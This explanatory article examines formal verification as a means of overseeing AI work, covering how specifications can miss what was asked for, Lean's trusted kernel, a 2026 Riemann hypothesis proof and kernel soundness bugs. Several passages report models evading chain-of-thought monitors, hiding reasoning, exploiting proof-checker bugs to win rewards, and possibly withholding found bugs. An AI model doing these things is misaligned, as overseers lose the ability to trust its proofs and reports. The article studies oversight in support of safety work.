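# Formal Verification of AI Outputs as Oversight, and the Limits of Semantic Faithfulness

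## Why check the output when the reasoning cannot be read

Formal verification means proving, with logic that a machine checks, that a piece of work such as a program or a mathematical argument meets a precise written standard in every case the standard covers. Mathematicians and engineers built the tools for human work, but since about 2024 several researchers have proposed using them to supervise AI. A model that writes a program would also write a proof that the program meets the standard, separate software would check the proof, and nobody would have to follow how the model produced either one. The proof shows only that the program meets the written standard, so the approach also depends on whether the standard matches what somebody wanted. Researchers call this match semantic faithfulness, which means that the formal statement has the same meaning as the ordinary-language request behind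 it.

### Supervising work that people cannot check

The wider problem is scalable oversight, or how people can supervise AI systems whose work they cannot fully check. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives two definitions. Amodei and colleagues (2016) defined it as making good use of limited human attention while training AI models. In that case people could check the work but don't have the time to check all of it. For example, *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) describes a task in which an expert would have to read carefully through a set of documents to produce a single training label. Bowman and colleagues (2022) defined it as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task needs, in which case people may be unable to check the work however much time they have. Researchers have proposed protocols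 such as debate, in which two models defend different answers before a weaker judge. Some protocols have worked in limited settings, but *Comprehension Audits* found no documented case of a frontier lab using one in production.

Models write faster than anyone can read, so it is hard to check an answer by reading how the system reached it. Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, reports a colleague's worry that people therefore skim the text, trust it and move on. The computation inside the model is even harder to follow. It consists of activations, long lists of numbers that Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe as opaque to a human reader. They trained one model to turn activations into English and another to turn the English back into activations. When they audited Anthropic's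 model Claude Opus 4.6 with this method, the translations showed the model treating some situations as tests, though its written output did not mention this. Some researchers are more hopeful about reading the internals directly. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that most individual neurons in current models are understandable. But knowing what the neurons respond to is not enough to explain why a model gave a particular answer.

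The chain of thought, the working that a model writes out in ordinary language before it answers, may not reflect what produced the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews experiments in which researchers planted a hint in the prompt and models often answered from the hint without mentioning it. The newest models have made the problem worse. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra found that the model includes incriminating information in its chain of thought less often than its predecessor did and can sometimes evade the company's monitors. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Davies and Bearman (2026) note in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that Google DeepMind called its Gemini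 4 Argon harder to monitor than past models, though still legible. OpenAI's evidence of evasion comes largely from tests that told the model to evade, and written reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to solve the problem. The chain of thought is therefore still worth reading but too weak to rely on alone, and OpenAI concluded that auditing also needs other techniques.

### Sorting a list

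Formal verification checks only the output, not the reasoning behind it. It starts from a requirement, which is what a person asked for in ordinary language. Somebody then writes a specification, which states precisely, in a formal language, the conditions the output must satisfy. For a theorem, the specification is the formal statement to be proved.

Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *claimcheck*, use a simple example. The requirement is "sort a list". A natural first specification is that the output is in increasing order:

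> for all positions i < j in the output, output[i] ≤ output[j]

An engineer could test a program against this by running it on a few hundred lists. But testing covers only finitely many inputs, as *Intent Formalization* (2026) points out, and a program that passes every test may still fail on a list nobody tried. A proof covers every possible input. People write such proofs in a proof assistant, such as Lean, Isabelle or Rocq, which is software that checks each step. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, notes that researchers have used these tools to build a verified operating system kernel, C compiler and cryptographic protocol stack, but that few industrial engineers use them.

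A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list always satisfies the condition, because an empty list has no two elements that could be out of order. A proof assistant will rightly accept a proof that the program is correct, even though the program is useless.

The specification lacks a clause requiring the output to contain the same items as the input:

> for every value v, the number of times v occurs in the output equals the number of times v occurs in the input

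Given the list [3, 1, 2], the value 3 occurs once in the input and never in the empty output, so nobody can now prove the empty-list program correct. If the clause required only that every input item appear somewhere in the output, without counting occurrences, it would still rule out the empty list but would allow a program that turned [2, 2, 1] into [1, 2]. Small slips can also make a specification too strict. With "<" in place of "≤" in the ordering clause, the list [2, 2] has no acceptable output, so no program could pass. With both clauses written correctly, every list of numbers has exactly one acceptable output, and any program that meets the specification sorts numbers, however strange its code.

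An ordinary test that gave the empty-list program [3, 1, 2] and expected [1, 2, 3] would have caught the error. The proof covered every possible list, not just one, but it missed the error because it checked only the one property that somebody had written down.

The verifier's verdict does not reveal this. Amster and colleagues' benchmark includes 182 mismatched pairs of requirement and specification in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and the code in all 182 passes verification. Amster and colleagues selected the pairs for this property, so the number does not estimate how often such mismatches occur in practice, but it does show that passing verification is no evidence that the specification is correct.

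### Built right, and the right thing built

Since the 1980s, software engineers have described this gap as the difference between verification and validation. *From Natural Language Requirements to Graphical User Interfaces* (2026) quotes Barry Boehm, who in 1984 described verification as checking whether we are "building the product right" and validation as checking whether we are "building the right product". In ordinary development, engineers verify a system by checking each part against its specification, and validate it by letting users try the result. The empty-list program passes verification against the ordering clause, but it would fail validation because users who entered numbers would get back an empty list.

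Formal verification answers the verification question about as strongly as possible, but it does not address validation. A reader commenting on von Hippel's *The Scalable Formal Oversight Research Program* (2026) made a similar point. Formalizing a problem splits it into two questions. A machine can check whether the work follows from the specification, but nobody can settle from inside the formal system whether the specification captures the world.

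When AI models do the work, a model may well write the specification too. In autoformalization, an AI model translates ordinary language into a formal language. This saves the labour of the few people who can write formal languages, but the model can mistranslate, and the verifier does not check the translation. For programs, *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) defines a faithful specification as one that allows exactly the behaviours the requirement allows. The ordering clause alone fails this definition because it allows behaviours that the requirement does not.

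That study gives a model both the requirement and a program that may contain bugs, and asks it to write the specification. A faithful specification should make verification fail on a wrong program, so when a wrong program passes, the specification may be too weak, or the model may have copied the program's behaviour into it. For example, a model shown the empty-list program might write the specification "the output is empty", and the proof would then succeed.

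### Reading the statement instead of the proof

The case for formal verification as oversight rests on a difference in size between a proof and the thing it proves. Miranda sets it out for mathematics, and the argument runs in four steps:

1. A proof may be too long and intricate for a person to check line by line.
2. The statement it proves may still be short.
3. A machine can check the proof against the statement, by fixed rules and with the same result every time.
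4. A person therefore needs to check only the statement.

Miranda's example is Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers x, y and z satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. The theorem can be stated in one sentence, but its proof runs to hundreds of pages. If somebody writes both in the proof assistant Lean, the proof is checked by Lean's kernel, the small part of the program that accepts or rejects proofs. A person has to confirm that the Lean statement correctly expresses Fermat's Last Theorem.

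The argument also applies to programs. Dodds (2026) notes in *What Happens to Software When Proof is Cheap?* that mathematicians use Lean to formalise theorems and engineers use the same tool to prove that code behaves correctly. A sorting program might be ten lines long, or thousands of lines that split the work across many processors, with an even longer proof, but the specification is the same two clauses in both cases. How much a person has to read depends on what they asked for and hardly at all on how clever the solution is, so the approach might keep working as models become more capable.

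Checking the output also suits the way language models behave. A correct proof is hard to find but easy for a machine to check, so a model can propose any number of candidates, including wrong ones, without anyone having to trust them. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) concludes that a model's errors can at worst waste time and computing resources, provided the checker works correctly.

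*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes one researcher's attempt to work this way on a large scale. Over five weeks, using consumer AI subscriptions, the researcher directed a small fleet of AI agents to build everything from application code down to a processor design sent for manufacture. No person reviewed any proof, and human attention went to statements, designs and rulings instead. The project's log of caught errors is numbered up to 256, and no incorrect proof reached the final record. That is expected when a kernel checks the proofs, but it doesn't show that every statement was the right one.

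The person has less to read than a full proof, but more than the main statement. Miranda also includes the definitions and assumptions, and the sorting example shows why. The clause about items relies on a function that counts how often a value occurs. If someone defined that function to always return zero, the clause would hold even for the empty-list program, since zero equals zero, and a reader who looked only at the two clauses would see nothing wrong.

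Much of the argument depends on whether statements are short and easy to check. Miranda holds that checking a translation takes dramatically less work than checking a proof, and that a wrong statement with a valid proof is worse than no proof. The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem is clearly easier to check than its proof, since it needs only whole numbers and powers. Specifications for large software are harder to check. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* describes work at Imperial College London, with experts at Google, on the rules for control flow in SPIR-V, a language for programs that run on graphics processors. The official specification of those rules had known faults. The group wrote a small formal model and compared it with the official text, several test suites, a validation tool and the judgement of experts. Each disagreement exposed a mistake in at least one of them,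 and some of the mistakes were in the specification. According to the same paper, the software that runs language models is attractive to verify because it has a clean specification, which is unusual for a large software system.

### Scalable Formal Oversight

A research programme called Scalable Formal Oversight has formed around this argument. An early version of the name appears in the title of a 2024 talk by Evan Miyazono, the founder of Atlas Computing, *Formal Scalable Oversight @ Intelligent Cooperation Workshop 2024*. Another of his talks, *Formally Scalable AI Oversight Through Specifications*, starts with the burden that more capable AI will place on human reviewers. It then discusses the Guaranteed Safe AI proposal, in which AI systems produce intermediate outputs that people can verify. Von Hippel, who set out the programme's open problems in 2026, credits the current name to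 Miyazono and to Mike Dodds of the research company Galois, and applies it to any plan to contain an AI system by formal means.

*Proofs, Not Prayers*, a letter by von Hippel, gives the example of a person who asks a model to build a calculator app and then prove that it has no vulnerabilities or unintended behaviours. A proof assistant checks the proof. The approach also includes formal monitors that limit what an AI agent may do while it runs. Von Hippel favours it mainly because the check applies to the output, so it works the same way whether the model is honest, confused or trying to deceive. He accepts that it works only where people can state and prove what they want.

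The common alternative is to have one language model judge another's work. That is far easier to set up, and it works on an essay or a travel plan as readily as on code. But the judge produces its verdict by the same sort of probabilistic text generation that produced the work, and persuasive wording can sway it. *FormalJudge* (2026) tries to keep some of the convenience. A language model breaks a person's intent into small constraints, and then Dafny and an SMT solver check whether an agent has met them. An SMT solver is a program that decides whether logical formulas with numbers and other data can all be true together. *FormalJudge* presents the result as immune to persuasion, which is fair for the checking step. But a language model still translates the intent into constraints, and if a constraint leaves something out, an output can pass without doing what the person wanted, as with the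 empty list.

The argument therefore depends on whether people can trust the proof assistant and whether the statement it checks means what the person asked for. A proof assistant is itself software, so a capable model that cannot prove a statement honestly might find a bug that lets a false proof through.

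## How a proof checker certifies work from an untrusted author

Lean handles untrusted authors by having a small program, the kernel, decide whether to accept a proof. People and AI models write Lean proofs with the help of the elaborator, a large layer of notation, shortcuts and automation. The elaborator translates their work into a minimal logical language, and the kernel checks the translation one inference at a time. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* compares the kernel to an auditor, who can tell whether the accounts add up without knowing the business. If a bug in the automation produces a faulty proof, the kernel rejects it. A false proof can get through only if the kernel or something it relies on is faulty.

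### Checking a small theorem

Leonardo de Moura, who started the Lean project in 2013, uses a small example in the presentation *Lean*. Here it is with a name for the theorem and one extra line:

```
def odd (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, n = 2 * k + 1
theorem three_is_odd : odd 3 := ⟨1, by decide⟩
#print axioms three_is_odd
```

The check has four steps:

1. Somebody fixes the statement. The first line defines "odd": a natural number n is odd if there is some k for which n = 2k + 1. The second line then gives the statement, "odd 3", between the colon and the sign ":=".
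2. The author submits a proof, which is everything after ":=" in the second line. In this case the author offers 1 as the value of k and tells Lean to confirm by calculation that 3 = 2 × 1 + 1.
3. The kernel checks that the proof establishes the statement. If the author had offered 2 instead of 1, Lean would have rejected the proof, because 2 × 2 + 1 is 5.
4. The third line lists the axioms, the assumptions that the proof uses without proving them. This proof uses none.

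Longer proofs usually rely on up to three standard axioms. One lets a proof pick an element from any non-empty collection without specifying which, and the other two concern when two things count as equal. Any other axiom listed for a proof needs an explanation. For example, "sorryAx" means the proof has a gap, often because someone typed the placeholder "sorry" in place of an argument.

According to Lean's reference manual, acceptance means the kernel has accepted a proof of the statement from the definitions, theorems and axioms in the current file and the files it imports. This check would not detect a wrong definition, as with the counting function in the sorting example. If someone had mistyped the first line as n = k + 1, Lean would accept a proof that 4 is odd, using k = 3.

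### Why the author does not matter

The kernel receives only the finished proof, so its verdict does not depend on who wrote the proof or how.

Using proofs to certify work from an untrusted source predates AI-written proofs. *Proof-Carrying Code*, published by George Necula in 1997, describes how a computer can check a program from an unknown source before running it. The receiver publishes safety rules, for example that the program may use only certain parts of the memory. The sender attaches a proof that the program obeys the rules, and the receiver checks the proof. The sender does the hard work of finding the proof, and the receiver does not need to know who the sender is. If somebody alters the program on the way, the receiver rejects it unless the altered program also obeys the rules.

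Researchers are now applying the idea to Linux, which lets users load small programs, called eBPF programs, into the core of the operating system. A built-in verifier screens these programs. *Keel* (2026) describes a scheme in which some programs also carry a proof, so that Linux can accept programs that the verifier could not approve alone.

A proof checker removes the need to trust a proof's author only if the author's files cannot interfere with the check. Ordinary Lean files can interfere, because they may contain programs that run while Lean processes the file and can do anything on the machine that other software can do. Lean's manual therefore distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are designed to mislead the user or exploit a bug. It puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious category. For an honest proof, the manual says it is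 enough to look for the blue check marks that appear beside an accepted theorem in the editor. It recommends a much stricter procedure for high-risk cases, such as unaligned AI.

The stricter procedure uses a tool called comparator. A person first writes the theorem statement in a separate file, called the challenge, on a machine they trust. Comparator then builds the submitted proof inside a sandbox, an isolated environment where hostile code can do no damage, and exports the result as plain data. Outside the sandbox, it checks the data with Lean's kernel, an independently written checker, or both. It also confirms that the theorem in the submission is the same as the one in the challenge, and rejects the submission if the author has proved something easier instead.

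### The Riemann hypothesis

In November 2026 mathematicians had to use these methods on a proof that nobody had read. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is that every zero of the zeta function, apart from a known series, has real part ½. The function is closely tied to how the prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked on the hypothesis for about six weeks with the company's model Claude, and on November 20 he posted a four-page statement and a proof in Lean. Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) puts the Lean proof at 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files.

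The proof had no human-readable version. Alpöge admitted he was not yet an expert in the parts of the argument that Claude had worked out. Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* reports his later comment that the Lean code "is full of garbage obviously, but compiles". In ordinary mathematics, an author who could not explain the proof would have trouble finding a referee. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* expected that reviewers could need weeks even with Lean, since they would have to check the stated theorem and look for unfinished steps and extra assumptions.

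The communities that maintain Lean and Mathlib, its shared library of formal mathematics, needed a day to certify the work. In a joint announcement on November 21, they confirmed that both the statement and the proof were correct. The Mathlib Initiative and the Lean Focused Research Organization, the nonprofit that develops Lean, endorsed the announcement. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, kept a public log of further checks.

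Nine days before the certification, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London published four questions to ask about any proof said to be verified in Lean. According to Xataka, the questions are whether the statement is the right one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves exactly that statement, and whether it exploits a flaw in Lean.

Whether the files compiled was the easiest question to settle. Dozens of people built them and got the same result, and Sutherland compiled all 175,187 without an error. According to ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*, a separate rebuild on a machine with no network connection reproduced the 61.5-billion-byte proof file exactly. Comparator and a similar function in another checker, con-leche, confirmed that the files proved the statements they were supposed to prove. The axiom report showed only the three standard axioms, so the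 proof did not assume the hypothesis.

To rule out a flaw in Lean, the communities ran the proof through several checkers. They used an inert export, as comparator does, so no code in Alpöge's files could affect the outcome. Nanoda, a checker written in a different programming language from Lean's own kernel, accepted the whole proof in just under 28 minutes, and con-leche accepted it in a little over three. A third checker, lean4lean, stopped on five files when it reached a limit on computing steps, but passed them once Sutherland raised the limit. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that con-leche and another checker, con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof.

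The communities certified the result before every run had finished. On November 22, *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) reported that Lean's official kernel had accepted every file separately but was still checking the full export. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, later repeated the checks and found no errors. Rubinstein also released a draft to help colleagues understand the proof's mathematical methods, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The argument may become easier to follow, since Alpöge has suggested that much of the material could prove unnecessary.

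Buzzard's remaining question, whether the statement is the right one, needed a human reader. The formal definition of the hypothesis in Mathlib fits on one line. In ordinary notation it is:

> for every complex number s with ζ(s) = 0, if s is not one of −2, −4, −6, … and s ≠ 1, then the real part of s is ½

A reader has to know why the condition s ≠ 1 is there. The zeta function has no value at 1, but a function in Lean must return a value for every input, so Mathlib assigns one there and the statement excludes that point. The reader also has to trust the definition of ζ, which is much longer than one line, and the underlying definitions of complex numbers and real parts.

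Alpöge and Claude wrote none of this. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had described the formal statement more than a year earlier, as part of a project to build the theory of the zeta function and its relatives in Mathlib. The project also used these definitions to prove known results, including Dirichlet's theorem on primes in arithmetic progressions, which is good evidence for the definitions because a serious mistake would probably have made a known theorem impossible to prove. Mathlib's maintainers had also checked the statement, according to *Did you prove it?*, the Lean community's guide for people who claim to have proved something in Lean. Sutherland tested it by checking whether the new theorem could be used to prove other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis.

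The case was unusually favourable because the problem was 167 years old, experts had agreed on its formal version before anyone had a proof, and the statement came from people with no stake in the result. A person who asks a model for new software has no such statement in a library to check the result against. Alpöge's files also prove a generalized version of the hypothesis, which covers a family of related functions called Dirichlet L-functions.

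The check also did not explain the mathematics. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, called the formal proof "exceedingly likely to be correct" but added that no human understood it yet. This may be acceptable to a supervisor who only needs to know whether a result is true, but it is a greater loss for mathematicians, who also want to know why it is true.

### The trusted base

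The trusted base is everything that must work correctly for a verification result to be valid. For a proof in Lean it has five main parts:

- **The kernel**, which must reject every invalid proof.
- **The axioms**, which must not contradict one another. From a contradiction, anything follows, so a single bad axiom would make every statement provable.
- **The compiler**, which turns Lean programs into fast machine code. It matters only for proofs that take the result of a compiled calculation on trust.
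- **The imported definitions**, which must have the meaning that readers expect.
- **The software that runs the check**, including comparator, its sandbox and the operating system.

Neither Claude nor the 17 million lines that Alpöge published are on the list. But most of the parts on it have failed at some point or could be made to fail, and several of the failures became known in 2026.

### Gaps, extra axioms and compiled code

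The simplest failures don't require a bug in Lean. An author can declare a false axiom and prove things from it, or leave a gap in one theorem and use that theorem to prove another. In the second case, blue check marks still appear beside the final theorem. The axiom report catches both problems because it covers everything the proof depends on. Under the Lean community's guide, a proof is acceptable only if the report lists no axioms beyond the three standard ones.

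Some calculations are too slow for the kernel, so Lean lets an author run them as compiled programs and accepts the results without checking them. If a compiled program gives a different answer from the one the kernel would compute, an author can use the difference to prove any statement, even a false one.

Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a fault in one of Lean's low-level text-handling functions, which the security company found while testing a code review method with the model GPT-5.6. The company used the fault to produce an absurdly short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem, and Lean displayed the blue check marks beside it. The fault affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1, and the developers have since released a fix.

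The kernel was not at fault, and the trick shows up in the axiom report. Since version 4.29, Lean has added a separate axiom to the report for each compiled calculation that a proof relies on without verification. Independent checkers have no access to Lean's compiler, so they cannot confirm such proofs. Anyone who needs independent confirmation must require proofs that avoid compiled code, as the Riemann proof did.

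### Bugs in the kernel

A bug in the kernel is more serious because the axiom report can still look clean. Lean's developers fixed two such bugs in one week of July 2026. Patrick Hulin found one of them with the help of the model GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Lean's release notes for July 22, an attacker could exploit that bug only by running hostile code in the same process as the kernel, so a check with comparator was safe.

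The other bug got past comparator too. On July 25 Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. Nobody had proved it. Kumar's disproof had no gaps that Lean could detect, but it was invalid because it exploited a missing check in the kernel. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a plain contradiction and reported the bug. The developers had a fix an hour later.

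The blogger skybrian, in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, reproduces parts of de Moura's account. The bug was a programming error, not a hole in Lean's logic. The disproof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, the main independent checker. Nanoda made the check that was missing from Lean's kernel, but it had an unrelated bug, and the disproof exploited both bugs. Another researcher had reported the nanoda bug, and its developer had fixed it, about a week before the Lean bug became known. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the model had seen the nanoda report.

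The usual remedy for kernel bugs is to run several independent kernels, on the theory that they are unlikely to share a mistake. A Lean presentation from June 2026 lists four, written in three programming languages, and describes a public site where anyone can submit another and compare the results. The Collatz episode supports the theory to some extent, since fooling two checkers took two separate bugs and an up-to-date nanoda would have rejected the disproof. But an author who can search one checker for bugs can also search a second. Checkers may also be less independent than their number suggests. Lean4lean had the same bug as the official kernel because its developers had carried over that part of the official design. Its approval of the Riemann proof therefore adds less assurance than nanoda's.

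AI models played a part in both July discoveries. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix for the Collatz bug, suggested that the bug was found when it was because models had become strong enough to find it. If so, the models that write proofs are also getting better at finding ways around the checker. People published or reported these bugs, and the developers fixed them within days. A model that found such a bug and did not disclose it could use it to get false proofs accepted.

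A model can exploit a bug in a proof checker without looking for one. Lean accepted three invalid proofs from DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a theorem-proving model that DeepSeek released in 2025, because of a bug that the developers have since fixed. Companies often train such models by rewarding them whenever Lean accepts a proof, so an invalid proof that Lean accepts earns the same reward as a valid one. Training can therefore teach a model to exploit a bug that no person knows about.

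### Verifying the checker

Developers can also prove that the checker itself is correct, as *Keel* does for Linux. BCF, the earlier checker for eBPF proofs, had several bugs, which the researchers confirmed through methods such as failed proofs, test inputs and reading the code. Such bugs are dangerous because eBPF programs run in the operating system's kernel.

Keel is a replacement for such a checker, with machine-checked proofs of its main properties. The proofs show that its logic is sound, that it does not leak memory or perform operations that C leaves undefined, and that its time and memory use grow only in proportion to the size of the input. The checker is also separate from the mathematical rules it applies, so Linux developers can add rules more easily.

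AI tools helped write Keel, including the checker and its proofs. The researchers chose the design and the theorems to prove, and Lean checked every proof. They could use an untrusted author because its proofs were checked, just as Linux can accept programs from an untrusted author because it checks them before running them.

Verification moves trust elsewhere but does not remove it. Keel's proofs depend on Lean's kernel and its three standard axioms, and the part that connects the checker to its C code needs two more axioms, from a formal model of the C language. The same is true of con-leche and con-ron. The claim that a checker never accepts a false proof is itself a theorem, which another checker has to verify and a person has to read. Verification still lets developers concentrate their scrutiny on a few theorems about one small program, and everyone who uses the program benefits.

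According to Lean's manual, a user who follows the strictest procedure must still trust that Lean's logic is sound, that comparator and its sandbox work, and that no single proof can exploit bugs in all the checkers. More checkers and more verification can make such failures less likely. The user must also trust that the challenge file contains no human errors, because additional checkers cannot catch them.

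A reader can also misunderstand a statement that looks correct. Lean lets authors redefine notation, even for the natural numbers and basic arithmetic, so somebody could prove a trivial fact that looks exactly like Fermat's Last Theorem. The manual advises anyone in doubt to investigate the statement and every definition it refers to. Some independent checkers can print the statement without custom notation, although this raw form is harder to read.

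## What it means for a formal statement to be faithful

No program can directly check whether a formal statement means the same as the requirement behind it, so researchers use programs to check substitutes, such as whether the statement has a proof or is logically equivalent to a trusted version. Each substitute accepts some unfaithful statements or rejects some faithful ones.

Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *The Faithfulness Gap*, take their example from calculus: "Every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum." A compact set of real numbers is one that is bounded and includes its own boundary points, such as the interval from 0 to 1 with both ends. Here are three attempts to state the theorem precisely, for a function f that is continuous on a compact set K:

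- **A:** If K is not empty, there is an x in K such that f(y) ≤ f(x) for every y in K.
- **B:** There is an x in K such that f(y) ≤ f(x) for every y in K.
- **C:** If K is not empty, then for every y in K there is an x in K such that f(y) ≤ f(x).

Only A is faithful. B is false because K can be empty, in which case it contains no x. C is true but trivial, since for each y you can choose x = y. Swapping "there is" and "for every" removed the claim that a maximum exists.

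### Compiling and having a proof

The weakest test is whether the statement compiles, meaning that Lean can read it and its parts fit together. It catches nonsense such as adding a number to a set, but A, B and C all pass. In *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela et al., 2026), an AI agent translated 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean. Of these, 198 compiled, but human reviewers confirmed that at least 54 of those were mistranslations.

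A stricter test is whether the statement can be proved. B fails this test, but C still passes, and its proof is much easier to find than A's. The test also rejects some good translations, because if a requirement is false, a faithful translation of it is also false and has no proof. Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis was as faithful before November 2026, when nobody could prove it, as it is now.

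### Matching a reference

If people already have a formal version they trust, called a reference formalization, they can compare a new statement with it. Requiring identical text is too strict. In *Rethinking and Improving Autoformalization* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), experts labeled 200 pairs of statements, each a model's translation and its reference. They judged 70 pairs equivalent, and none of those had identical text.

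Partial overlap with a reference translation is also a poor guide to faithfulness. BLEU, a score from research on machine translation, measures how many short runs of words two texts share. Lu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *FormalAlign*, give the example of a puzzle in which 7 ligs equal 4 lags and 9 lags equal 20 lugs, and the task is to show that 80 lugs equal 63 ligs. If a is the value of a lig and c is the value of a lug, the conclusion should be 63a = 80c. A faulty translation ended with 80c = 63, which leaves out the value of a lig. It compiled, and its BLEU score against the reference was 0.90 out of 1.

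Two expressions in Lean are definitionally equal if Lean can turn one into the other by calculating and unfolding definitions. The result depends on how the definitions are written. For a natural number n, for example, n + 0 is definitionally equal to n, but 0 + n is not. Definitional equality recognised only 8 of the 70 equivalent pairs.

### Provable equivalence

Logical equivalence is more forgiving. Two statements P and Q are equivalent, written P ↔ Q, if each implies the other, however differently somebody has worded them. Mohammad and Sheikh build their definition of faithfulness on this idea. They do not assume a single correct formalization, because competent mathematicians would write different ones. Instead they imagine a probability distribution over all the formalizations that such mathematicians would accept for a requirement N. A candidate F is ε-faithful to N if

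> Pr[ T proves F ↔ I ] ≥ 1 − ε

where I is a formalization drawn at random from that distribution and T is the background theory, in this case Lean with Mathlib. With ε = 0.1, for example, F must be provably equivalent to at least 90% of the acceptable formalizations, weighted by how likely each one is. Nobody could write out the distribution in practice, so the definition serves to say what a test should estimate.

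The definition has a serious flaw, which it shares with every test based on provable equivalence. Suppose that T proves both F and I. Then T also proves F ↔ I, in two steps:

1. To show that F implies I, assume F, ignore it, and give the proof of I.
2. To show that I implies F, assume I, ignore it, and give the proof of F.

So 1 + 1 = 2 is provably equivalent to every other theorem, including Fermat's Last Theorem. Until the Riemann hypothesis was proved in November 2026, nobody could show that it was equivalent to 1 + 1 = 2. Anyone can now do so by citing the proof, although neither statement has changed its meaning. *SemantEq* (Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that needs only facts already in Mathlib: "5 is prime" is equivalent to "the square root of 2 is irrational". Any two statements that T can disprove are also provably equivalent.

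Statement C is therefore provably equivalent to A. If every acceptable formalization of the requirement is a theorem, both C and 1 + 1 = 2 satisfy the definition with ε = 0. The definition still excludes B, which is false. Li and colleagues point out that better provers make the problem worse in practice, because they can separately prove both statements in more unrelated pairs.

Program specifications are less exposed to this problem. Some outputs meet the condition "the output is in increasing order" and others do not, so two specifications are equivalent only if the same outputs meet both for every input. The ordering clause for sorting is therefore not equivalent to the full specification, because a program that always returns the empty list meets only the ordering clause. But the problem returns when comparing finished theorems, because once a program has been proved to meet each specification,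 the two resulting theorems are equivalent.

### Restricting the proof

One response is to accept only simple proofs of equivalence that make use of both statements. Liu, Zheng and colleagues designed a test of this kind, called BEq, on the view that people regard two statements as equivalent when they can see the connection quickly. It works as follows:

1. Assume that the reference is true, without proving it.
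2. Search the library for a fact that completes a proof of the candidate. If that fails, have a language model attempt short proofs using only eleven basic commands.
3. Accept a proof only if it uses the reference.
4. Swap the two statements and repeat. The pair passes if both directions succeed.

In one of their examples, both statements are the same theorem about finite groups. In one, the size of the group is even, and in the other, it leaves remainder 0 when divided by 2. The proof converts one phrase into the other and then applies the assumed statement. A proof that 1 + 1 = 2 implies Fermat's Last Theorem would have to contain a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which is far beyond what a small model can produce with eleven commands.

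On the 200 labelled pairs, BEq accepted 51 of the 70 equivalent pairs and none of the others. Checking only one direction would have accepted at least 16 non-equivalent pairs, and allowing more powerful commands also caused an occasional error.

The drawback of BEq is that it leaves many correct translations unresolved. Zhang and colleagues took 40 translations that an expert had confirmed and used BEq to compare them with other translations of the same textbook statements. Two language models asked to judge faithfulness had already approved every translation in the comparison. BEq certified 113 of the 183 pairs as equivalent and left 70 unresolved. It certified all 46 pairs that were identical apart from notation, but only 67 of the 137 others. The two statements in an unresolved pair may differ in meaning, or the search may have been too weak to connect them, and BEq can't distinguish between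 these cases.

*Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization* (2024) tries to recover some of these cases with BEq+, which replaces the language model with a fixed list of proof strategies. BEq+ recognised 48.3% of the correct translations in a benchmark called ProofNetVerif, compared with 30.9% for a version that only searched the library.

Restricting the search does not fully solve the original problem, because a proof can mention the other statement without needing it. To show this, Li and colleagues assembled 100 pairs of statements that are not equivalent, and BEq+ accepted 54 of them. It accepted all 18 pairs in which one statement was a copy of the other with an extra true claim added, and 13 of the 14 that paired a statement with an unrelated true fact. Li and colleagues chose the pairs to expose such errors, so the 54% does not estimate how often BEq+ is wrong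 in ordinary use. On 1,303 pairs from ProofNetVerif, it wrongly accepted 10.

The SemantEq method first defines which proof steps count as rewording. A proof may rearrange the logic of a statement, replace a phrase with one the library declares equal or equivalent, change variables, or weaken the statement, for instance by dropping one of two claims joined by "and". Each statement must be provable from the other using only these steps. Without help from library facts, they cannot turn "every natural number is at least 0" into "every natural number is at least 0 and equals itself", because they provide no way to add a new claim, however obvious.

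A program then checks the finished proof, whoever wrote it. Li and colleagues tried this with GPT-5.6 Sol. When they asked only for proofs that compiled, the model proved both directions for more than 40 of 104 non-equivalent pairs, and the program rejected all of those pairs. When they told the model to derive each statement from the other, the program accepted its proofs for 330 of 407 equivalent pairs. So a better prover can help the test recognise more rewordings without making it more lenient.

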